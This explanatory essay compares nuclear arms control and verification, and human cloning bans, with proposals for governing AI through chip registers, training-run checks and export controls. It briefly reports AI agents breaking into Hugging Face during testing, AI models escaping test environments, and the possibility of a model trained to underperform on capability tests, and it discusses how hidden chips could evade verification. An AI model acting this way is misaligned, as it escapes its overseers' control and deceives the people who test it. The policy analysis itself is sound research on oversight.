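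All this deals with material that a country has declared. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997, is aimed at secret sites. A country that accepts it must also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges (spinning machines that enrich uranium), and admit inspectors to more places, often with 24 hours' notice. The agency has no spies, so it relies partly on tips from national intelligence services. It can't force a country to comply, but if its board of governors finds that a country has broken its obligations, the board can report that country to the Security Council.

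### How Washington and Moscow checked each other

The superpowers relied on satellites rather than the IAEA to verify their first limits, the SALT agreements of 1972. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. Satellites could detect missile silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carried, so SALT froze only the number of launchers. Both countries went on adding warheads to their missiles.

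On-site inspection began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty eliminated all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors watched the two countries destroy nearly 2,700 of them. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty extended inspections to long-range weapons.

New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The two sides exchanged lists of their weapons twice a year, gave each missile and bomber its own identification number and notified each other when one moved. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile, and the host country removed its nose cone and showed them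 the warheads under covers, so they could count the warheads without learning how they were designed. The count was incomplete because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and excluded warheads in storage.

Baker considers the strongest systems to be the later US-Russian treaties, IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, and the global network of about 300 sensor stations that monitors for nuclear tests. None of them has had a known major failure. That record is impressive, but it can't include undetected violations, and countries planning to cheat can refuse the Additional Protocol.

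Detecting a violation did not always end it. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. When the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited, Russia denied it and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

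### How many states were stopped?

Scholars usually count about thirty countries that have at least explored building nuclear weapons. Ten built them, and nine still have them: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Libya gave up programmes or preparations at different stages. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996.

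South Africa is the only country to have built its own bombs and given them up. It had six when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1989. Soviet-backed Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and his government was preparing to give up white minority rule. South Africa dismantled the weapons before it joined the NPT in 1991, so the treaty did not cause the decision. The government did not reveal that it had built them until 1993. The IAEA then spent months comparing old production records with the remaining uranium, which gave other countries reason to believe South Africa had given up its weapons.

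Iraq was an NPT member when it secretly tried to enrich uranium in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in others nearby. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, and the shock led governments to create the Additional Protocol. In early 2003, inspectors with much wider powers correctly reported no sign that Iraq had revived the programme, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

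North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in in 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the deception fourteen years before the test, but no outside power was willing to accept the consequences of stopping the program.

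The number of nuclear weapons worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. In an essay that Lebanon24's *تقرير* summarises, US Senator Edward Markey says arms control helped cut the American and Russian arsenals by about 88%. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* puts current stockpiles at 3,700 warheads for the United States, 4,400 for Russia and about 600 for China. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* gives a higher figure of more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, which makes sense if it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

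### What remains in late 2026

New START expired in February 2026, and for the first time in decades no treaty limits American and Russian strategic weapons. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the disarmament campaigner Daryl Kimball writes that President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits. Both accounts may be true, since an informal deal need not have included those limits. The six months have now passed, and negotiations on a successor have not begun.

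Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States wants China in any new treaty, but China replies that its arsenal is far smaller. Portal Obronny says China also has a military reason to refuse: it promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its modest force must be able to survive an attack, and the disclosures that verification requires would help an enemy find that force.

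Under older arrangements, the United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches and run crisis centres around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China could join such measures first and later observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach. But the paper warns that a limit without formal verification could be unstable.

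Safeguards in Iran are in worse condition. A 2015 agreement had capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% uranium-235 and given inspectors extensive access. The United States abandoned it in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60%, close to the 90% that bomb designers prefer. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States then bombed three nuclear sites, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% (Libnanews, *Iran*, 2026). At 60%, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

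Nobody outside Iran can now confirm where this material is. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA found that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September but could not enter the other facilities. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the 2025 attack, and JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that they do not know exactly where it is. None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything, as Libnanews stresses.

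The board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. The council is divided, and its sanctions committee could not function, according to Kossaify (2026) in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Iran maintains that the earlier UN resolutions against it have expired. It also argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime, in a memorandum reproduced in Mehr News Agency's *ايران*. In November, Russia and China joined Iran in making full inspections conditional on an end to attacks and threats, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The United States, Britain, France and Germany respond that no country may suspend safeguards on its own.

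Iran's legal case is weak, since the NPT lets members withdraw but does not let them choose which inspections to accept. Its practical complaint is stronger, because inspectors had been counting the uranium until the bombing began, and the attacks deprived the agency of information that might have shown whether Iran was building a weapon.

### What explains the restraint?

Horror at Hiroshima explains little by itself. Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The first international agency took more than a decade to create, and in the meantime the Soviet Union and Britain built bombs. The Cuban missile crisis is a better explanation. A diplomat who helped to negotiate the NPT remembered it as the trigger, and Baker cites an IAEA report and the strategist Thomas Schelling in support of that view. The crisis frightened the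 United States and the Soviet Union, the two governments whose cooperation mattered most. But France and China refused to join the 1963 test ban, and China tested its first bomb the following year.

Mutual vulnerability helps explain the treaties between the superpowers. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so a few hundred extra missiles added little safety. Each side could therefore accept a limit with little loss of security, and save money. Mutual vulnerability does not explain why countries without nuclear weapons decided not to build them.

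Scarce material slowed those countries down. Enrichment and plutonium plants are expensive, take years to build and are hard to hide, which gave other governments time to notice and object. Japan and West Germany had the money and the engineers, but an American promise to defend them reduced their need for a bomb. Where a promise was not enough, Washington used threats. It pressed South Korea in the 1970s to cancel the purchase of a French plutonium plant, and it twice made Taiwan stop work that could have led to a weapon. It was much less insistent with Israel, and with Pakistan while it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

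Scholars disagree about how much the NPT has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Sceptics argue that countries join when they have already decided against the bomb. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined only after ending their programmes, while Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined and pursued weapons anyway. In his 2015 article on American "strategies of inhibition", the historian Francis Gavin treats the treaty as one tool alongside alliances, sanctions and threats of force. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tested the sceptics' objection statistically in 2016. After adjusting for their estimate of how inclined each country was to join, they still found that members were considerably less likely to pursue weapons.

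Their result is hard to confirm, because so few countries have tried to build a bomb and nobody can observe how the same decades would have gone without the treaty. But the NPT and American pressure are only partly rival explanations. The treaty gave Washington a rule to enforce and inspectors to provide evidence, and it assured countries like Sweden that their neighbours were not arming in secret. North Korea shows how little the rule achieves when no country will bear the burden of enforcing it.

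It is also uncertain how much credit the treaties deserve for smaller arsenals. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and had shrunk by about a quarter before any treaty required reductions. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The end of the Cold War probably did more than any agreement to make the deep cuts possible. The treaties gave each side confidence that the other was cutting too, which mattered most for the long-range missiles that each side feared.

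## Which lessons of nuclear arms control carry over to AI?

Several people who build AI compare it with nuclear weapons. Elon Musk has called AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist who urged colleagues in 1939 to keep their fission research secret. These examples come from a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that disputes the comparison and is available in Russian on Minval. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has held up the IAEA as an example for AI, according to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, AI Frontiers, 2025).

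Altman and Hassabis use the nuclear comparison to argue for an international agency. In July 2026, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican and called for a halt to the nuclear and AI arms races, as Diaz-Maurin reports in *AI for peace* (2026). Others use the same comparison to argue for going faster. Rebecca Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, that a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". If the comparison can support both racing and restraint, it can't settle the choice between them. Its usefulness depends more on which part of nuclear history someone uses, and for what purpose.

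### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language studies that dealt mainly with AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded studies that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to cover AI weapons. She sorted the rest into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

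Research on the early development of nuclear weapons mostly concerns the 1930s and 1940s. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because key ideas would leak even with security like that at Los Alamos, and rivals would be close behind. Research on international security concerns how rival powers can avoid disaster. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex technologies requires a lot of trust, since each side risks exposing its own secrets.

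Research on international institutions for AI often discusses the IAEA, but most of it stresses how much AI differs from nuclear technology. Many researchers therefore want to combine functions from several existing bodies. Research on domestic regulation draws more on nuclear power stations than on nuclear weapons. One proposal borrows the rule that an operator must show in advance that certain risks are below a set level, and another borrows the special liability laws for nuclear accidents. Hatz finds the research on domestic regulation fairly optimistic.

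Her main finding is that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not alike. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability. The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, borrows one from Schelling, who imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but each can raise the chance of an accident. Nuclear history also provides warnings. The Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as a way to preserve American dominance, suggests that rivals will reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Finally, the analogy widens the range of options that people might consider. An international monopoly on AI chips is harder to dismiss as too radical when American officials once seriously proposed international ownership of uranium mines.

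Hatz is right about concepts and options, but nuclear history can provide warnings for AI only if the two cases are more alike than she suggests they need to be. A failed plan is a warning only if the causes of its failure are present again, and one of those causes was Stalin's determination to have his own bomb. Her selection criteria also favour people who find the comparison useful, because they exclude short critiques with no nuclear case study. An official deciding whether inspections would work on data centres needs a comparison of the tools themselves.

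### Chips in place of plutonium

The main nuclear tools have the following counterparts in AI.

| Nuclear tool | Closest AI counterpart | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for uranium and plutonium | A register of advanced chips | With changes: chips are easy to count but hard to detect, and a given capability takes fewer of them over time |
| Declarations of nuclear sites | Declarations of data centres and their hardware | With changes: large sites are hard to hide, but small ones are not |
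| On-site inspections | Checks on what the chips have computed | With changes: the methods still need development |
| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident chips and server racks | With changes: a sealed chip can still do forbidden work |
| Swabs that pick up traces of enrichment | None | Fails |
| Supplier controls | Chip export controls | Yes, as a way to gain time |
| Limits on finished weapons | Limits on copies of a trained model | Fails once the file is public |
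| Collection of public information | A database of AI developments | Yes |
| Voluntary reports by states | Voluntary reports by developers | Yes |

Training a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips, much as making a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues based their 2024 argument about controlling compute on this similarity. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them in ways they can't control data and algorithms.

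Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium. Measurements of plutonium always contain some error, but a manufacturer can number every chip, and an inspector can then check whether each one is present. A missing chip is harder to find than missing plutonium, though. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, note that nuclear inspectors can discover the tiniest traces of the materials they look for. A smuggled chip emits no radiation and leaves no dust that inspectors could detect.

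The larger difference is that the number of chips an evader needs can fall as algorithms improve. If a training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so finishing the run in that time takes about 29,000 chips. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year, then two years later the run takes a ninth of the compute, and about 3,200 chips can finish it in 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling, the power demand falls from about 40 megawatts to about 4.5. If the world had ten million such chips, inspectors would at first need to notice that 0.3% of them were missing, and two years later 0.03%.

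Researchers dispute the threefold rate. A group at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, or close to threefold a year, with a range of five to 14 months. After two years, the run would still need about 8,800 chips at the slowest rate in that range, but only about 1,000 at the fastest. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later argued that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale, which would mean that someone with few chips benefits less.

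A chain reaction takes a minimum amount of plutonium, and the IAEA has kept its threshold at 8 kg for decades. The compute needed to train an AI system to a given capability falls over time, so a limit on training compute would have to come down regularly to catch the same capability, as Baker recognises. Each reduction would bring more developers under the rule, perhaps eventually including universities and ordinary businesses.

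Chip controls are better suited to slowing the leading developers than to keeping an existing capability from spreading. The leaders use efficiency gains to build stronger models rather than cheaper ones, so they still need enormous numbers of chips. A country that only wants to match the leaders' models from two years ago needs far fewer.

### Declaring data centres

The AI counterpart of a nuclear declaration would be a list of data centres and the equipment in them. Companies and governments may consider the locations sensitive, but Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons.

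In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. For each tool, she asked how complex an AI version would be, whether it would require cooperation between countries, who would want it, and how soon it could start. One of the tools is the physical inventory listing, which records the type, quantity, form and exact location of every item of nuclear material at a site. The AI version would list chips, servers, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. Developers or data-centre operators would submit it in confidence, as states do with their nuclear declarations.

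Krawec rates this tool's feasibility as low because it requires a central body with the power to demand the lists. That obstacle is political, since operators need to know what equipment they own anyway. A government could order them to hand over the information, and two governments could exchange their lists without creating an agency.

No list would include a secret site, and Iraq exploited the same gap in the early nuclear safeguards. Baker records that every weapons programme those safeguards missed came to light or ended before it produced a bomb. This is partly because a secret enrichment plant takes years to build and run. But someone who already had a hidden stock of chips could complete the training run in the example above in 100 days, so an annual inspection might come too late. A site drawing 40 megawatts would be hard to hide from satellites and the electricity company, but one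 drawing 4.5 megawatts could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre.

### Checking a training run

Even with a perfect count of chips, inspectors would still need some way to find out what the chips had computed. Plutonium can't become a weapon while it stays in a sealed container, but a chip in its declared rack could be forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model.

Baker considers rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and relies on a technical proposal that Yonadav Shavit published in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would later choose chips at random and check that each saved fingerprint matched a run in the records, if necessary by repeating a small part of the calculation.

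Random checks can be efficient when the forbidden training run is large. Suppose a company secretly uses 29,000 of its 290,000 chips for such a run. If inspectors examine 44 chips at random, they have just under a 1% chance (0.9⁴⁴) of missing it. If efficiency triples each year, the same run needs only 3,200 chips two years later, and inspectors must examine more than 400 for the same confidence, which is still manageable. The calculation assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are and that nobody has tampered with the fingerprints.

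Baker asks whether secrecy, cost or the lack of precedents would pose difficulties for such a system that nuclear inspections have not already overcome. Developers would worry that inspectors might steal their models or data, much as governments worried about inspectors near their warheads. He thinks methods that confirm compliance without revealing the model could reduce this worry to a level that states accepted in the nuclear case. He roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than nuclear safeguards, provided they cover only large-scale development in data centres and ordinary consumer chips don't offer a way round them. On precedents, he notes that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. International safeguards, for example, covered only research reactors at first.

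Baker concludes that if researchers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips, and governments set up a limited system that they can quickly expand, verifying AI agreements will be comparable to problems that arms controllers have already solved. Without that work, it will be harder. He says governments were less willing in 2023 to pay for verifying AI agreements than nuclear ones, though he expected that to change if the dangers became more pressing. The study therefore gives a reason to start developing the methods, but it doesn't show that a treaty signed today would be enforceable.

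Two further problems have no close nuclear parallel. First, training a model is hard to tell apart from using it, because the same chips do both. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks, much of the computing is just running the model. Second, some dangers arise outside training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so inspectors who checked only training runs would have found nothing wrong.

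Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. Physicists know what 8 kg of plutonium can do, but developers have to test a model to learn its capabilities. One of Baker's sample rules would stop a training run when the model reached a certain level of skill in cyberattacks. Under that rule, inspectors would have to verify test results as well as computing work, and a developer could cheat by training the model to do badly on the test.

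### Supplier controls and chip exports

Of the tools of nuclear arms control, export controls have needed the least adaptation for AI, because in both fields a few suppliers withhold something that others can't yet make themselves. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on conditions for selling sensitive equipment. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of the machines used to make such chips.

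Kahn and Horowitz doubt that export controls on advanced chips will work for long. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which is effective only while its members control something nobody else can get. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Chinese companies also have a strong incentive to make their own, and slightly less advanced technology is already spreading quickly. In their view, export controls give a country limited time, and the value of the controls depends on how the country uses it.

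Smugglers have evaded controls on nuclear equipment as well as chips. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Supplier controls still made bombs slower and more expensive to build. But delay is less valuable in AI, because each year a buyer needs fewer smuggled chips to reach the same capability.

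American chip controls also lack the incentive that the NPT gave countries to accept inspections. Under the treaty, countries that accepted them could buy reactors and fuel. The United States does not offer China chips in return for admitting inspectors to its data centres, so the controls encourage China to build its own industry without giving it a reason to accept verification. Some proposals would add such an incentive. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would combine domestic regulation, wide sharing of AI's benefits, and restrictions on supplies to countries that stay out. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would allow powerful chips only to countries with adequate regulation of their own, according to Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*. Countries without nuclear weapons have long complained that the NPT lets a club of advanced states decide what everyone else may have,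 and both plans would invite the same complaint.

Chip controls can do little about a trained model once its developer has published it, because a government can't recall every copy of a file the way it can destroy a warhead and verify the destruction. Sastry and colleagues accept this limit, and Hatz warns that it could undermine controls on hardware. The best defence is to keep the file from leaking, but the Soviet espionage Ord describes is a discouraging precedent.

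### Tools that need no new agency

Krawec found better prospects for two tools that involve no inspections. One is modeled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System, a database that searches news reports, government publications, scientific articles and social media for nuclear keywords. It collects new items twice a day, labels each by country and facility, and uses AI to rank them by relevance. Analysts then spend five minutes to an hour a day confirming or discarding entries for the countries they cover. A similar system for AI could collect model announcements, patents, research papers and shipping records for chips. Krawec rates such a system as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

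Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some states send the IAEA more trade data than their agreements require, or send it more often. AI developers already publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec suggests adding incident reports, the results of tests by simulated attackers, and news of outside audits. Companies might agree to this in the hope of avoiding stricter laws.

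These tools are feasible partly because they require so little, but for the same reason they would reveal little about a developer that wanted to hide something. Voluntary reports also depend on what a company knows. OpenAI had not noticed the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, so it could not have reported it then. Krawec responds that the IAEA draws its conclusions by comparing sources rather than trusting any one of them. For instance, the number of chips a company declares should be consistent with its purchases, electricity use and satellite pictures of its buildings. This method carries over to AI with little change, although it can't produce a reliable answer if all the sources are weak.

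### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI has too many uses to fit the nuclear framework. The most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb, and nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. This is a good reason not to restrict AI in general, but a weaker objection to a rule that applies only to training runs above a very high size threshold. Such a rule would leave nearly all users alone, at least until the threshold has to be lowered.

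The objection also assumes a clear boundary between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, which Röhrlich disputes. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where the line was, and that governments drew it through political, legal and technical negotiation. The long dispute over how much enrichment to allow Iran is an example. The lack of a natural boundary in AI therefore does not by itself rule out an agreement. But nuclear negotiators had a stable quantity to argue about. Uranium enriched to 60% will be as close to weapons grade in ten years as it is today, while the danger of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP changes as methods improve.

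Kahn and Horowitz add that even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This makes it harder to say what counts as breakout, but it can also make verification easier, because a small violation that brings only a small advantage needn't be caught immediately. The advantage would be larger if a modest lead let one side automate AI research and extend that lead. Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead, but they regard it as an unproven concept.

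The *Foreign Affairs* essay emphasises that governments built the bomb and still control it, while private companies with strong commercial motives build AI faster than governments can regulate it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, also consider the leading laboratories powerful actors in their own right. Gibbons finds a similarity as well as a difference, because one president can order a nuclear launch and the head of one company can release a model that others may use to harm millions.

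Private ownership doesn't put an industry beyond inspection. Companies own most of Japan's nuclear reactors, and the IAEA inspects them because the Japanese government accepted safeguards on their behalf. The American order that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models shows that a government can act against an AI developer too. It is less certain that governments will do so when the companies are a source of national wealth and power. Dodge and Hochberg stress how much AI could amplify a state's power in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), and this is why the United States and China are investing so heavily. Nuclear weapons had the same appeal, and the superpowers accepted limits only after each had enough of them to destroy the other.

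Afina and Lewis argue that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI because it is intangible and open release makes it "difficult, if not impossible, to contain". They are right about models that are already public. They mention the supercomputers used in training but don't consider whether inspectors could monitor those instead, an approach Baker examines.

They prefer other models for AI, such as a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits and a gradual release of new products, and an international panel of experts like the one on climate change. Kahn and Horowitz also favour standard-setting bodies, including those for aviation and telecommunications. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* recommends studying how states have handled other information technologies rather than weapons. Such bodies suit products that everyone will have, and they avoid having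 to decide who may have them. But a check at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which mostly involved an unreleased model. A drug-style regulator would need powers over tests before release, like those the Food and Drug Administration has over clinical trials. It would also have no authority over a laboratory in another country.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* makes a more sweeping criticism. Nuclear accidents continued even with states in charge, and the article takes this as a sign that neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety. But those accidents show only that regulation was imperfect. To judge whether it helped, we would need to know how many accidents there would have been without it.

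The last major objection is that AI has had no Hiroshima. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay takes the danger more seriously but doubts that the recent escapes of AI models from test environments will create lasting political pressure, because they did little damage and most people have no experience of anything like them. But Hiroshima itself did not lead directly to control. Röhrlich adds that the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about their technology's future as officials are about AI's now, and some believed they couldn't stop the bomb from spreading at all.

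Her reply removes one obstacle, but governments may still need a near-disaster before they will accept inspections. The essay notes that the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo, finally prompted serious limits on nuclear weapons. A similar crisis over AI might end in an actual disaster, and the essay concludes that waiting for one is too dangerous.

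LaRoche and Panda, two nuclear policy specialists, argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. This fits Baker's advice to begin with a limited system and expand it later. The outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit could try out ways of checking training runs without waiting for a treaty. But their access depends on an American company's consent, and an international system would also need China's consent.

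## What stopped human cloning?

Nuclear arms control has a long record of treaties, inspections and violations. Human reproductive cloning has no inspectors and no global treaty, yet 29 years after scientists announced the first cloned sheep, nobody has produced evidence of a cloned child. The cloning bans may deserve little credit for what looks like a better result with much less effort. A ban can only prevent attempts that people would otherwise have made, and it isn't obvious that many people would have tried to clone a child, or that they would have succeeded.

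### How cloning works

*Somatic cell nuclear transfer*, the technique that produced the first cloned sheep, creates an embryo whose nuclear DNA all comes from a single body cell, rather than from an egg and a sperm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cloning*, a scientist removes the nucleus, which holds most of the DNA, from an unfertilised egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell. An electric current then prompts the egg to divide. Conditions inside the egg reset the body cell's DNA, so genes that were switched off when the cell became skin or muscle can work again, and the egg develops as if a sperm had fertilised it. By about the fifth day, a successful embryo is a ball of 125 to 225 cells called a blastocyst.

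Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used this method to make Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult. They took udder cells from a six-year-old white-faced ewe and fused them with 277 emptied eggs from black-faced sheep. Only 29 of these became embryos fit to transfer, and 13 surrogate ewes received them. One gave birth to a lamb with a white face, like the ewe that supplied the udder cells. Dolly was not a perfect copy of that ewe, because a little DNA sits outside the nucleus, in the mitochondria that supply a cell's energy, and Dolly's mitochondrial DNA came from the egg. A human clone would be something like an identical twin born decades later in a different family.

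Scientists clone embryos for two purposes, and the procedure is the same until the blastocyst forms. In reproductive cloning, someone transfers the embryo to a uterus. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, a scientist takes the embryo apart to obtain stem cells, which can grow into any tissue of the body. Such cells would match the patient who supplied the DNA, so the patient's immune system would be less likely to reject them. A law against cloned babies can prohibit either making the embryo or transferring it. A ban on making embryos also ends research cloning, and most of the political fight was about which step to prohibit.

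### A patchwork of national laws

Within about a week of the news about Dolly in February 1997, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to observe a voluntary moratorium. The funding ban was largely symbolic, according to The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, because Congress had already stopped paying for research that creates or destroys embryos. The article is part of a 2015 report by the Witherspoon Council, a group of American scholars who want to outlaw all human cloning. Three months after Clinton acted, his bioethics commission called any attempt to create a child by cloning morally unacceptable "at this time". It recommended a federal ban that would lapse after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

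Congress never passed a ban on human cloning. The House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 in 2001 to outlaw the creation of any cloned human embryo, and it passed a similar bill in 2003, but the Senate voted on neither. A 2007 bill that would have banned only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a uterus failed in the House, 204 to 213. Opponents called such bills "clone-and-kill" laws because a researcher who made a cloned embryo could only freeze or destroy it. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, which also recounts these votes, seven states banned all human cloning as of 2015, ten banned only reproductive cloning, and more than half had no law on the subject.

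The closest thing to a federal rule on human cloning in the United States is a 1998 letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hospital and university review boards. In it, the agency told them that anyone who wanted to clone a human being needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions.

Other governments acted faster, but *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed thirty countries and found no two with identical rules. Australia and Canada prohibited both kinds of cloning. Belgium prohibited only the reproductive kind, as did China, which used ministerial regulations rather than a statute. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, adopted a protocol against cloning human beings in 1998. It binds the countries that ratify it, but only 23 of the 47 members had done so by 2016,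 according to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017). Germany and Britain, which both forbid reproductive cloning at home, never signed it.

### Why there is no treaty

France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 to prepare a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. A draft from Costa Rica would have banned all human cloning, while a competing draft from Belgium would have banned only reproductive cloning and left each country to prohibit, suspend or regulate other kinds. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to put off the question for two years. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, India's delegate said all states agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned but did not agree on how to ban it.

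Each camp preferred no treaty to the other's draft, so neither had reason to give way. Supporters of Costa Rica's draft wanted a total ban, and feared that a ban only on cloning babies would implicitly endorse research that destroys embryos. Supporters of Belgium's draft wanted the narrower ban, because a total one would have ended research they hoped would lead to cures. A failed negotiation also did them little harm, since any government that disliked cloning could ban it at home.

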